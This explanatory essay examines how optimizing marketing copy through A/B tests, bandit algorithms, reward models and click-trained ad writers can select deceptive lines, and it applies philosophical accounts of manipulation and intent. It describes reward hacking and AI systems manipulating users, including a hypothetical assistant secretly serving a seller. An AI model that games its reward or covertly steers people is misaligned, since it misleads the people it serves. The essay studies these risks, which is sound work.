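# What the optimization of marketing copy shows about manipulation by AI

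## How is marketing copy optimized, and why study it as an experiment?

Marketing copy is the wording of advertisements, headlines and promotional emails. The basic tool for optimizing it online is the A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns people to see different versions, counts how many respond to each, and keeps the version that does best. Language models now write many of the versions, and some companies train the models directly on the results.

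Marketers have selected text by its effect on people for years, and on a very large scale. This is relevant to AI safety because developers also train chat assistants on people's reactions. A system trained to get a certain reaction might get it through deception (causing a false belief) or manipulation (influence that bypasses a person's judgment or exploits its weaknesses, with or without a false statement).

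### One campaign, step by step

Suppose a shop wants to announce new boots to 50,000 email subscribers. Its copywriter drafts two subject lines for the same email: "Our autumn boots are in" (A) and "Guess what just arrived" (B). The shop's software picks 10,000 subscribers at random to receive A and another 10,000 to receive B, waits six hours, and sends the better performer to the remaining 30,000. Klaviyo, which sells email marketing software, uses the same proportions as an example in its instructions. Indiana University's *How does A/B testing work?* suggests 10% of the audience for each version and 80% for the winner. Only chance decides who receives which line, so if the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the subject line is the cause.

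The shop can compare the lines on three rates. The open rate is the share of delivered emails recorded as opened. The click-through rate (CTR) is the number of clicks divided by the number of times an item was shown; here, each delivered email counts as one showing. The conversion rate measures how often emails lead to the action the sender ultimately wants, usually a purchase or sign-up.

| | A: "Our autumn boots are in" | B: "Guess what just arrived" |
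|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Opens (open rate) | 2,000 (20%) | 2,400 (24%) |
| Clicks (CTR) | 300 (3.0%) | 280 (2.8%) |
| Purchases (conversion rate) | 30 (0.30%) | 24 (0.24%) |

B wins on opens, and A wins on clicks and purchases, so the winner depends on which rate the shop chose beforehand. Klaviyo offers all three and recommends the open rate for subject lines. Mailchimp, a competitor, offers opens, clicks or revenue. If the other 30,000 subscribers behave like the test groups, sending them B will sell 72 pairs of boots, compared with 90 for A.

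The shop cannot be confident of that, however. A gap of 400 opens is far larger than chance would produce, but chance could easily produce a gap of six purchases. Because purchases are so rare, a test needs many more people to tell two versions apart by purchases than by opens. This is the practical reason for using a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is harder to measure. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues at Meta (2025) gave the same reason for working with clicks. They called conversion the true goal but found it too sparse and noisy to use.

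Real tests can show larger gaps than the boot shop's. Upworthy, a US media site, tested its headlines heavily between 2013 and 2015, and *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reprints some of the results. For one article, "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" got 15 clicks from 2,675 showings, a CTR of 0.56%. A headline presenting Yoko Ono as the only obstacle to gas fracking in New York got 34 clicks from 2,734 showings, or 1.24%. Readers saw the headline, sometimes with a picture, and reached the article only by clicking, so neither the article's quality nor the headline's accuracy could affect the count.

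### Automating the loop

An ordinary A/B test keeps sending people the weaker version until the test ends. This is a problem for a news site because, as Ye and colleagues point out, an article may go stale within a day or two. A bandit algorithm reduces the waste by shifting traffic towards the leading version while the test is still running. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines must divide the coins between learning which machine pays best and playing the one that has paid best so far.

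Thompson sampling, a common bandit method, keeps a probability distribution over each subject line's true open rate. The distribution starts flat and narrows as results arrive. For each recipient, the algorithm draws one value at random from each distribution and sends the line with the highest value. A line with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets the highest value and continues to be sent to some recipients, while a line with a long record of poor results is almost never sent. *Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) describes a steady shift in industry from fixed tests to adaptive methods like this one.

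Faster optimization makes the results less reliable. In *Increasing Students' Engagement to Reminder Emails Through Multi-Armed Bandits*, Yanez, Liut and colleagues (2022) tested three subject lines on roughly 1,100 programming students over 13 weeks: a question, a line with urgency and an emoji, and a plain reminder. By the end, the Thompson sampling data included 3,217 emails with the question and only 1,825 with the plain reminder. Yet no difference between the lines was statistically significant, and in that data the question had the lowest open rate, 60.07% against 60.36% and 60.60%. The students were no worse off, since the lines worked about equally well. But an instructor who looked only at which line the algorithm sent most often would have wrongly concluded that students responded best to the question.

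Best-of-N selection moves the choice to before anyone receives the message. It needs a reward model, a model trained to predict which text people will prefer or click. The training data can be pairs of texts from earlier A/B tests, each marked with its winner. The model learns to give every text a score *r* such that

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Equal scores mean even odds, and if A scores one point higher, it should win about 73% of the time. A language model then drafts N candidates, the reward model scores them, and the sender uses the one with the highest score. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, has chosen the subject lines of its notification emails this way.

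Best-of-N leaves the writing model unchanged. A company can go further and train the writing model itself on past results, as Meta did with a model that rewrites advertisers' text. Training repeats a cycle: the model writes a text, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the writing model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. Jiang and colleagues maximized the average of

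reward − β × (distance from the original model) − α × (length).

The distance term penalizes the model for drifting far from the way it wrote before, and the length term stops it from earning more reward just by writing longer ads. The weights β and α set how strongly each penalty counts. Neither penalty depends on whether the ads are true, so accuracy has to come from the original model's tendencies, the data or a separate check.

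The procedure closely follows reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chat assistants. In that method, paid raters compare answers and a reward model learns their preferences. Jiang and colleagues describe each click or non-click as a small piece of such feedback, so thousands of Facebook users in effect rate every ad. This similarity in training is the closest technical link between advertising and the assistants that AI safety researchers study.

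### How the measurements fail

All these methods depend on measurements that can be wrong, and open rates are the least reliable. An email sender detects an open through a tracking pixel, a tiny image that loads from the sender's server when the message appears on screen. According to Apple's *Mail Privacy Protection & Privacy*, the company's mail app by default downloads remote content, including these images, in the background whether or not the person engages with the email, so the sender's software records an open even if nobody opened the message. Benchmark Email's *What You Need to Know About Mail Privacy Protection (MPP)* (2022, updated 2025) repeats an estimate by the email firm Litmus that the feature accounts for more than half of all recorded opens. That figure is second-hand and comes from a vendor, but other vendors also treat the problem as serious. Customer.io, another email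 platform, reports "human opens" separately from machine opens in its *Email client metrics*.

Random assignment spreads automatic opens about equally across both versions, but they still shrink the measured difference. If half the boot shop's subscribers use Apple's feature and it registers an open for every one of them, rates of 20% and 24% appear as 60% and 62%. The gap is halved, and it comes entirely from subscribers who don't use the feature. Klaviyo still counts automatic opens in its tests, and suggests that customers who find the results hard to interpret use click rates.

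A winner can also be a fluke. A result is significant at the 5% level if two equally good versions would show a gap that large less than 5% of the time, but more than 5% of significant results can be flukes. *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, by Berman and Van den Bulte, analysed 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform for testing websites. It estimated that between 18% and 25% of significant results were false discoveries, meaning that the change had no real effect, mainly because about 70% of the tested changes did nothing. Out of 1,000 such tests, 700 compare equally good versions, and chance makes about 35 of those significant. If the tests also detect half of the 300 real differences, then 35 of the 185 significant results, or 19%, are false. The experiments date from 2014, according to MarketerHire, a recruitment company for marketers, and the exact shares may be different for email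 subject lines today.

Researchers disagree about whether marketers produce more false discoveries by stopping tests when the results happen to look good, a form of p-hacking. Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, found that about 73% of experimenters stopped just as a positive effect reached 90% confidence. Miller and Hosanagar (2025), in *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing*, found essentially no p-hacking in 2,270 experiments by 242 firms, and their simulations indicated that they would have detected even a modest amount. Even without p-hacking, testing many ideas that make no difference is enough to produce false discoveries.

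Email software often uses a looser standard than the 5% significance threshold. Klaviyo labels a result significant when the estimated probability that the leader is better exceeds 90% and each version has reached more than 50 people, and it can send out a winner that does not meet even this standard. A false winner usually does the shop little harm, since the two versions perform about the same, but it does harm when somebody draws a lesson from it. EMARKETER's *AI can optimize email campaigns* warns that winning versions routinely become default templates, and that AI tools that speed up testing can entrench weak methods.

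Tests on advertising platforms have a different fault. When an advertiser compares two ads on Facebook or Google, the platform divides the audience at random, but its targeting algorithm then picks the people in each half who seem most likely to respond to that ad. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) documented this "divergent delivery" in a test of 14 ads on Facebook, most of them recruiting for the City of Detroit. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw ads for a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of those who saw ads for a patrol officer. The gap is modest, but gender was one of the few traits Facebook reported, and the algorithm also sorts people by traits that the advertiser never sees and so cannot correct for.

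Divergent delivery can reverse a result. Suppose 5% of keen gardeners and 1.5% of other people click on a landscaper's ad A, while 4% and 1% click on ad B. Ad A does better with both groups. But if the platform shows A to an audience that is one-fifth gardeners and B to one that is four-fifths gardeners, A's overall CTR is 2.2% and B's is 3.4%. An advertiser who only wants clicks on that platform may reasonably choose B, but anyone who wants to know which wording is more persuasive would wrongly pick B. Email tests avoid this problem when the sender's software assigns recipients at random and delivers to all of them.

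### Is it a natural experiment?

In a natural experiment, circumstances outside the researcher's control vary the cause, so the researcher can compare outcomes with and without it. Most marketing tests don't strictly fit this definition, because marketers arrange them. An outage at Apple in July 2024 does fit, since no sender arranged it. Substack (2024), a newsletter platform, noticed that reported opens had dropped for some of its publishers. The whole drop was among Apple Mail users, and click-through rates held steady, so Substack concluded that people were still opening their newsletters as before. Spam Resource (2024), a blog about email delivery, reported the same drop on several other platforms. The outage showed that recorded opens can change substantially even when readers' behaviour stays the same.

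An A/B test of subject lines is an ordinary randomized experiment rather than a natural one, because the sender assigns the lines to recipients at random. It supports firm conclusions about which of two lines got more opens or clicks. The label "natural experiment" fits worst for the larger question of whether optimization makes a company's marketing more deceptive, because nobody randomly assigns companies to optimize or not. Runge, Geinitz and Ejdemyr found in *Experimentation and Performance in Advertising* that large Facebook advertisers who ran experiments got better results than those who did not, both at the time and afterwards. But those advertisers chose to experiment, and they may also have had better staff or better products. A finding that optimizing companies send more misleading email would face the same objection. Meta's trial is a partial exception, since it randomly gave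 nearly 35,000 advertisers either the click-trained writing model or one trained only to imitate good examples. But every advertiser in the trial had an AI tool, so it compared only two ways of training that tool.

### Why AI researchers might care, and the main doubt

Even without random assignment of companies, marketing offers evidence that is hard to get elsewhere. The tests record how real customers and readers behave in ordinary life, and the samples are very large. The Upworthy archive alone covers 32,487 tests and 538 million showings. The target is measurable, so researchers can check whether the text that won the clicks also served the purpose behind them. Legislators, regulators and courts have already set rules for when a commercial message misleads, so researchers don't have to invent their own standard of deception.

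The main doubt about using subject lines to study manipulation by AI is that they can exert only a limited kind of influence. A subject line is one short message, usually from a sender the reader knows is selling something, and a reader it fools may lose only a few seconds. An AI assistant can talk with a person for hours, adjust to each reply and draw on what the person has confided, and the person may regard it as an adviser with nothing to sell. Manipulation that works through trust or builds up over many exchanges cannot develop in a subject line. Marketing software is becoming slightly more tailored to individuals. Klaviyo offers its largest customers a tool that uses purchase history, location and other data to predict which version each recipient will respond to, but it still chooses among a few finished messages, and the recipient cannot answer back.

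## When does optimizing for opens and clicks become deceptive?

Optimizing for opens becomes deceptive when a subject line wins because it leads readers to believe something false. An A/B test cannot show this because it counts every open the same, whether or not the reader understood the offer. To find out whether a winning line is deceptive, someone has to compare it with the actual offer.

### Eight subject lines for one sale

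Suppose the boot shop cuts the price of six waterproof styles by 20% for two weeks and keeps its other 34 styles at full price. On the third day, it sends an email that shows the six pairs with their old and new prices. The email does not mention when the sale ends or that the boots come from a factory in Portugal. The copywriter could use any of these subject lines.

| Kind of line | Subject line | Belief it creates | Does the body correct it? |
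|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | "20% off six boot styles" | Six styles cost less (true) | Nothing to correct |
| Vivid but true | "Puddles ahead: six waterproof boots, 20% off" | Six styles cost less and keep water out (true) | Nothing to correct |
| Curiosity gap | "We did something to six of our boots" | Something unusual has happened (doubtful) | Yes, the reader finds an ordinary discount |
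| Vague praise | "The best boots you'll ever wear" | The shop thinks highly of its boots | No, but there is no definite claim to correct |
| Misleading by omission | "20% off boots" | Most or all boots cost less (false) | Partly: the reader sees six pairs, but may not realize that the rest cost full price |
| False urgency | "Last day for 20% off" | The sale ends tonight (false) | No |
| Fake personal reply | "Re: your order" | The shop is writing about an order the reader placed (false) | Yes, immediately |
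| Plain falsehood | "Italian-made boots, 20% off" | The boots come from Italy (false) | No |

The subject lines run roughly from honest to dishonest, but the more dishonest ones don't always do more harm. "Re: your order" is a blatant trick, and the reader sees through it as soon as she opens the email. She loses a few seconds and some trust in the shop. A false deadline is a more familiar marketing tactic, but nothing in this email contradicts it, so she may still believe it when she pays. Even if an email corrects a false subject line immediately, she has already opened it.

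Some political senders use deceptive tactics to get people to open their emails. *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* analysed more than 300,000 emails that over 3,000 US campaigns and political organizations sent during the 2020 election cycle. It measured six tactics for getting people to open an email and classed three as dark patterns that actively deceive recipients. A dark pattern is an interface designed to lead people into choices they would not otherwise make. The title's claim depends on a broad definition of manipulation that includes clickbait as well as deception. Clickbait is a headline or subject line that wins clicks by exaggerating, withholding or misrepresenting the content.

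Curiosity gaps are the hardest case to judge, because every subject line leaves something out. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, treat clickbait as an ordinary device taken too far. They allow a writer to hold back part of the story to invite interest, as long as the core claim stays in the headline. A headline becomes clickbait when it withholds an essential fact to force a click. By that standard, "Six of our boots just got cheaper" would pass, since it holds back only the size of the discount. "We did something to six of our boots" would fail because it leaves out the price cut itself.

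This works well for curiosity and emphasis, which come in degrees, but not for the false deadline, since no milder version of "last day" is true on the third day of a two-week sale. Even emphasis can become falsehood. To produce training data, Aperstein and colleagues had a language model rewrite neutral headlines as clickbait, with instructions to create curiosity and add no new facts. In one original headline, the White House budget chief expected a delay in hitting the debt limit. In the rewrite, he "reveals shocking delay in debt limit", which presents the expected delay as one that has already happened.

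A shop has to write something on the subject line, and whatever it writes will influence people, but that does not excuse choosing a misleading line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses an analogy to answer a similar defence of "nudges", the small changes in presentation that steer people's choices. Passengers on a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not entitle a job applicant to bump a rival out of the door on the way to the interview.

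### Which lines manipulate the reader?

The last four lines in the table are deceptive because each can create a false belief. Manipulation is a broader and more disputed concept. It can work without a false belief, and philosophers disagree about whether the lines in the middle are manipulative.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to somebody adjusting three psychological levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. People's beliefs should be true, and they should attend to the ones relevant to the decision. Their desires should match what they think they have reason to do. Their emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. A person acts manipulatively when they try to move somebody away from these ideals. This covers lies, deliberate omissions and true statements that distract. One of Noggle's cases is a charity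 scam that collects money for a good cause without mentioning how much of it goes on overhead. Writing "20% off boots" is the same kind of act if the copywriter hopes readers will think the whole shop is on sale.

For Noggle, the relevant ideals are the ones the influencer holds for the other person. He models this on lying, since someone who sincerely says the earth is flat is wrong but not a liar. Similarly, a copywriter who really thinks these are the best boots her readers will ever wear does not manipulate them by saying so. Noggle accepts this result for all sincere advertisers, "if any such there be". He also allows vivid and emotional language that gives a fact the weight the speaker thinks it deserves. The curiosity line is therefore manipulative if the copywriter thinks the discount would bore her readers and wants them to open the email anyway, but not if she thinks it is worth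 a look, because then she is directing them to something relevant.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. In one of its examples, friends parade fine martinis in front of someone who should not drink. They tempt her but do not manipulate her, because she can see what they are doing and take it into account. Other friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them. This counts as manipulation, even though she agrees that she should drink less, because they hide the plan from her.

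By this reasoning the curiosity line is not manipulative, whatever the copywriter thinks of the email. The subscriber knows that a shop sent the email and wants her to open it. She probably doesn't know that the line beat four others in a test, but Susser and colleagues don't require people to understand every cause of their choices. Their criterion is whether people's usually reliable assumptions about who is influencing them, and why, hold up. "Re: your order" exploits one of those assumptions, since people rely on "Re:" to mark a reply. The false deadline resembles their example of a car dealership manager who threatens to fire staff for refusing to work late, although she has no authority to do so. The staff know that she is pressuring them but don't realize that she lacks this authority, just as the subscribers know that the shop wants a sale but don't realize that the deadline is false.

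Visible pressure is a problem for the hidden-influence view. Suppose the shop writes, "You never open our emails. Did we do something wrong?" The reader can tell that this is a guilt trip, and most people would still call it manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises guilt trips and nagging as objections to the view. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who recognizes a guilt trip and gives in has still made her own decision, though for a bad reason. Noggle's account explains the case more easily, because the sender is trying to make the reader feel guilt she has no reason to feel.

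*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation more narrowly in one respect. It counts covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions as manipulation only when the objective is hidden from the user. A shop's wish to sell boots is no secret, so under this definition the false deadline in a promotional email would be deceptive but not manipulative. The same deadline would be manipulative if it came from an assistant that secretly worked for the shop while the user thought it was neutral.

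In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) address systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it. They describe four things a definition of manipulation could depend on (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) but do not commit to one definition.

A system has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so raises its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues represent this with a causal diagram, in which a path runs from the system's action, through a change in the person, to the reward. For the false deadline, the path runs from the subject line to the belief that the sale ends tonight, then to the open and the reward. The plain description has a similar path through a true belief. We therefore can't tell honest subject lines from deceptive ones by incentives alone, though incentives help predict what a system will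 learn.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues leave open which kind of ignorance counts. People may not know how the system decides, how its developers trained it, or even that it exists. If not knowing about the test were enough, all eight lines would be covert, including the plain description. The narrower standard in *Online Manipulation*, which depends on whether people's ordinary assumptions hold, is easier to apply to an email.

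One proposed test for harm is whether the person would have been better off, on balance, if the action had never happened. By this measure, a subscriber who hurries to buy boots because of the false deadline, and then wears them happily for ten years, has suffered no harm. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would disagree. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they accept that manipulation can damage economic interests, but they see the deeper harm as the challenge to people's autonomy. The happy customer still based her decision partly on a deadline that did not exist.

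### Does manipulation require intent?

Intent, the remaining item on Carroll and colleagues' list, causes the sharpest disagreement. Suppose a copywriter writes "Last day for 20% off" when she knows the sale has eleven days left. She is manipulating her readers on both Noggle's account and the hidden-influence account. Now suppose she misread the calendar. The email is identical, and just as many readers hurry to buy. On Noggle's 1996 account she has not acted manipulatively, because she was trying to inform people. Susser and colleagues must agree, because they hold that an influence is manipulative only if somebody intends to hide it.

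Noggle gives a practical reason for requiring intent. It makes little sense to forbid people to manipulate if they cannot tell when they are doing it, and they can be sure only of their own opinions. This argument is persuasive for a conversation between friends, but less so for a company that sends thousands of tested messages, because the company can check the winning messages against the facts before sending them.

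In a third version, a language model drafts the line instead of a copywriter, the line gets the most opens in software testing, and the shop's marketing manager approves it without checking the sale dates. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry, revised in 2026, considers an algorithm of this kind, which tries variations of a digital platform and keeps those that increase some target behaviour. Its possible answers include dropping the intent requirement, or keeping it and concluding that the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone. Some philosophers take a middle position, that technology manipulates in a looser sense or has "manipulation-like" influence.

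The accounts of manipulation most useful for marketing require carelessness rather than an intent to manipulate. According to the encyclopedia, Marcia Baron holds that aiming to get people to do what one wants, while being reckless about how, can be enough for manipulation. On Michael Klenk's view, people manipulate when they use a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons for the other person to do as they wish, even if they aren't reckless about any particular trick. A shop that chooses subject lines only by open rate fits this description well.

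Klenk's test may be too broad. A shop that looks only at open rates is just as careless when the plain description wins as when the false deadline does. Taken alone, the test would therefore make "20% off six boot styles" manipulative whenever the shop chose it by open rate without checking it. A more plausible standard for subject lines would require both carelessness and a bad effect, such as a false belief that the shop could easily have prevented. Under that standard, the marketing manager would be responsible for the false deadline, but sending an honest line would not count as manipulation.

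Susser and colleagues offer a different way to judge companies without knowing what they intended. They define "manipulative practices" as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Running unchecked drafts through an open-rate test might qualify. But they also say that manipulation must be hidden intentionally, so it is unclear whether a process could count if nobody involved intends to hide anything.

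Carroll and colleagues use "intent" in a technical sense that could apply to the software itself, without suggesting that it has a mind. Roughly, a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as planning how that behaviour affects some objective. One definition they discuss requires that the system have alternatives, be able to observe the result, foresee that its action will cause the result, and benefit from it. A bandit algorithm choosing among subject lines arguably meets all four conditions for opens, if an estimated open rate counts as foresight. It does not meet them for readers' false belief about the sale, which it neither observes nor predicts. A language model that reasoned explicitly that readers would think the sale was ending would be a different case.

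Carroll and colleagues also explain why leaving intent out is awkward. A system that is still exploring may do something covert and harmful once, by chance, and it seems wrong to call that manipulation. A bandit sends the false deadline to a few hundred people early on because it has not yet learned how any of the lines perform, so those messages look like accidents. Once the line has done well, the bandit sends it to thousands because it works, which looks more like a policy. Evaluators can therefore measure whether a system keeps using a deceptive line when the line raises its reward and drops it when it does not.

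Deception is easier to identify than manipulation if it means causing a false belief, because a false statement then counts whether the writer misread a calendar or lied. Philosophers usually define it more strictly. Carroll and colleagues report broad agreement that a deceiver must intend to cause a belief that he or she thinks is false. US law is mostly less strict. The legal scholar Willis points out in *Deception by Design* that federal law and most state laws on deceptive business practices do not require proof of intent. Willis limits her analysis to deception partly because society has not agreed where fair persuasion ends and unfair manipulation begins.

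### How a test selects a line that nobody meant to be false

The third version of the story involves no copywriter and requires no unusual mistakes. Suppose the language model drafts five subject lines, and nobody has told it when the sale ends. Four are true and would each get a 20% open rate if everybody received them. The fifth, "Last day for 20% off", is false, but it uses a common phrase in sale emails and would get 22%. The shop tests all five by open rate.

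| Recipients per line | Chance that the false line wins |
|---|---|
| 500 | 53% |
| 2,000 | 83% |
| 5,000 | 98% |

If all five lines were equally good, each would win 20% of the time. With 500 recipients per line, luck typically moves each measured rate by nearly two percentage points, about as much as the real gap, so one of the honest lines often wins. With 5,000 recipients per line, luck moves the rates by about 0.6 points, and the false line wins almost every time. Better testing makes the problem worse here because it more reliably finds the line that gets the most opens.

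Nobody decides to deceive. The model lacked a fact, the marketing manager asked for the most effective line, and the software correctly reported which line that was. Carroll and colleagues connect this kind of failure to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people optimize for it. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on the measured target in ways that miss the target's purpose. The mistake may also outlast the campaign. If the shop uses the winner as a template, or adds it to the data for a reward model, "last day" becomes an example of a good subject line.

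Producing more drafts also makes it more likely that at least one contains a false claim. If one draft in twenty does, the chance is 23% for a set of five and 92% for a set of fifty. But a larger set also contains more drafts without false claims, and a false one has to outperform all of them to be chosen.

Willis argues that when deceiving consumers is profitable, algorithms that optimize only for profit "will inevitably engage in deception". This is inevitable only if the candidates include a deceptive line, that line performs better than every honest one, the test is large enough to detect the difference, and nobody checks whether the claims are true. If a vivid, true line would get a 23% open rate in the boot shop's test, it will usually win a large enough test, and the shop will gain opens by being honest. Selection can produce deception without anyone intending it, but the argument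 doesn't establish how often this happens.

Of every 10,000 people who receive the false deadline, 2,200 open the email, compared with 2,000 for an honest line, so the deception accounts for only one open in eleven. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, Michael Phillips used a large body of evidence to argue that critics greatly overestimate advertising's power over consumers, and a gain of two percentage points is consistent with that. But the 200 extra opens don't measure how many people were misled, because many of the other 2,000 who opened the email may also have believed that the sale was ending.

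### Does measuring sales solve the problem?

One remedy is to reward purchases instead of opens, which works in some cases. Suppose 5% of people who open an honest email buy boots, but only 4% of those who open the one with the false deadline do, because some feel rushed or notice something is wrong. Then 1.00% of recipients buy after getting the honest email (20% × 5%), and 0.88% after getting the false one (22% × 4%). If the shop sends the email to all 50,000 subscribers, choosing the subject line by opens loses it 60 sales.

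The shop might not discover this, because purchases are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between open rates of 20% and 22% at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 6,500 recipients per line. To detect the gap between purchase rates of 1.00% and 0.88%, it needs about 100,000 per line, twice its mailing list. A small company can therefore easily find that a false deadline increases opens without ever finding that it reduces sales.

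A deadline may also make people buy, as marketers expect. The false line produces more sales if more than about 4.55% of openers buy, since 22% × 4.55% is about 1.00%. It can therefore put off some customers and still sell more. If the deadline makes people hurry, and 6% of openers buy, the shop makes about a third more sales.

| | Open rate | Openers who buy | Sales per 50,000 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
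| Honest line | 20% | 5% | 500 |
| False deadline, some readers put off | 22% | 4% | 440 |
| False deadline, readers hurry | 22% | 6% | 660 |

In the last row, the deceptive line also wins on sales, which are closer than opens to what the shop wants but still measure the shop's success rather than the customer's understanding. Some of the extra 160 sales may come from people who would have bought later in the sale anyway, in which case a longer test would show a smaller gain. The gain would disappear only if all the extra buyers were of this kind, or if enough of them returned their boots.

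Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media and video sites. Several platforms have considered optimizing for longer-term results, partly to reduce clickbait. This removes only the tricks that fail in the long run, and it gives the system more opportunities to influence people gradually, which is harder to detect.

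The shop could instead check the claims directly, comparing each draft with the terms of the sale and discarding the false ones before testing the rest. Willis proposes changing the law to encourage something similar. Courts would look at whether a company's customers bought under false beliefs about important facts, which would give companies a reason to maximize profit only among messages that leave customers with accurate beliefs. The shop could check its buyers' beliefs by asking a sample of them when they thought the sale would end. That would cost more than counting opens, but it would detect the false deadline even if the deadline increased sales.

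### When does reputation punish deception?

The main argument against worrying about this is that deceived customers do not come back. A shop depends on its subscribers, who can ignore its emails, unsubscribe, or tell their friends. Hurwitz (2020), in *Designing a Pattern, Darkly*, argues that regulators should first use their existing legal powers against dark patterns, and that the market should have a chance to respond to the remaining problems before governments adopt new rules.

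Concern for its reputation gives the boot shop a financial reason to avoid a false deadline only if the deadline would drive away enough subscribers. Suppose the shop sends 50 emails a year and each one leads 1% of recipients to buy. An average subscriber then buys one pair every two years. In the case where readers hurry, the false deadline brings in 160 extra sales, so the shop would have to lose 320 subscribers, or 0.64% of the list, to cancel the gain within a year. If subscribers usually stay for four years, losing 80 would eventually cancel it. The longer customers usually stay, the more a seller loses when they leave, and one who never expects to deal with the same people again loses nothing.

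For reputation to deter deception, customers also have to discover it. The reader of "Re: your order" knows at once that the shop tricked her, and she can unsubscribe right there. Someone who bought boots because of a false deadline finds out only if she goes back and sees that the sale is still on, which she has little reason to do after buying. A customer who paid for Italian boots may never learn that they came from Portugal. Reputation therefore works better against lines that the email itself corrects, which tend to do less harm, than against claims that readers still believe when they pay. If a shop announces a "last day" every week, its regular subscribers will learn to ignore it, but new subscribers won't have had the chance.

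Even when customers punish a company, its testing software may not record it. A test that closes after six hours counts the extra opens but not the people who unsubscribe the next month. The software will keep choosing subject lines that damage the company until somebody connects those lines to the lost subscribers. A company can reduce this problem by following each test group for months and including unsubscribes and complaints when it judges the winning line. But if it sends a different winner every week, it will struggle to tell which one drove people away.

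Deception may also harm other senders. Luca and Scott Morton warn in *Do Your Digital Design Choices Take Advantage of Customers?* that technology companies that exploit customers risk undermining trust in the whole digital ecosystem. If people see so many false deadlines that they stop believing any deadline, a shop whose sale really ends tonight will lose sales because its competitors lied. Each sender keeps the whole gain from its own deception but bears only part of the loss of trust, so even companies that care about their reputations may deceive more than is good for them as a group.

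## What did tests of human-written headlines and emails reward?

To judge whether AI makes marketing copy more deceptive, we need a baseline from tests in which people wrote the copy and software only counted the clicks. The largest public record of such tests comes from Upworthy, which tested several headlines for every article it published. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021), in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, released 32,487 of its A/B tests, run between January 2013 and April 2015. The tests compared 150,817 "packages", each with a headline, a picture and sometimes a short description.

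### How Upworthy ran its tests

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) reports that Upworthy's editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story. They picked the most promising ones, and the website showed each visitor one version at random. The average version was shown about 3,600 times and clicked about 54 times. An editor followed the test on a dashboard, decided when to end it, and could overrule the results or start again with new headlines.

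The writers tested only packages that they expected to do well and included no plain headline for comparison. The differences recorded in the archive are therefore probably smaller than the difference between an attractive headline and an ordinary one.

The archive records how often headlines were shown and clicked, but not whether readers finished the article, whether they felt misled, or whether the headline was accurate.

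The archive also has a technical flaw. Matias (2024) reports that 22% of the tests, all from between June 2013 and January 2014, may not have assigned visitors properly. To load pages faster, Upworthy stored copies of them in a cache, which probably gave everyone the same package until the stored copy expired, then switched to another. Visitors at different times of day may differ, so those tests cannot reliably show which headline was better. The archive's creators alerted seven research teams that had used the data to study cause and effect. All seven repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and none of their findings changed materially.

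### Which words won more clicks?

Some of these teams first received a sample of 4,873 tests, which they used to form hypotheses. They got most of the remaining data only after reviewers approved their plans. This unusual safeguard prevented them from trying many ideas on the full archive and reporting only the ones that worked.

Robertson and colleagues used this procedure to test the newsroom saying "if it bleeds, it leads". They counted positive and negative words in 53,699 headlines from 12,448 tests and compared headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the CTR by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%, in relative terms. The average CTR was 1.39%, so adding a negative word raised clicks from about 139 to 142 per 10,000 showings. A single test would need roughly two million showings of each headline to detect such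 a small difference reliably, so Upworthy's editors could not have seen it in any one test. Researchers could detect it only by pooling thousands of tests.

Words associated with sadness increased clicks, words associated with joy or fear reduced them, and words associated with anger had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues had expected fear and anger to increase clicks, because earlier studies linked both to what people share on social media. They suggest that people choose differently when they read in private than when they share in public.

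Upworthy replied that the gains were modest, the data were old, and a negative word does not make a headline negative. One of its examples, "5 times Jimmy Carter proved the haters wrong", contains two negative words but praises Carter. It shows that a headline can use negative words without being gloomy or untrue. The objection is a good reason not to conclude that readers want bad news, but it does not change the measured effect of the words.

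In *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) compared the click-through rates of 24,333 pairs of headlines, each pair for the same article and with the same picture. If only one headline used "I", "me" or "my", their estimates imply that it had a 56% chance of getting the higher rate, other things being equal. The chance was 54% for a headline with a negative word and 46% for one with a word such as "we" or "our". Using "he", "she" or "they" raised the chance, as did greater length.

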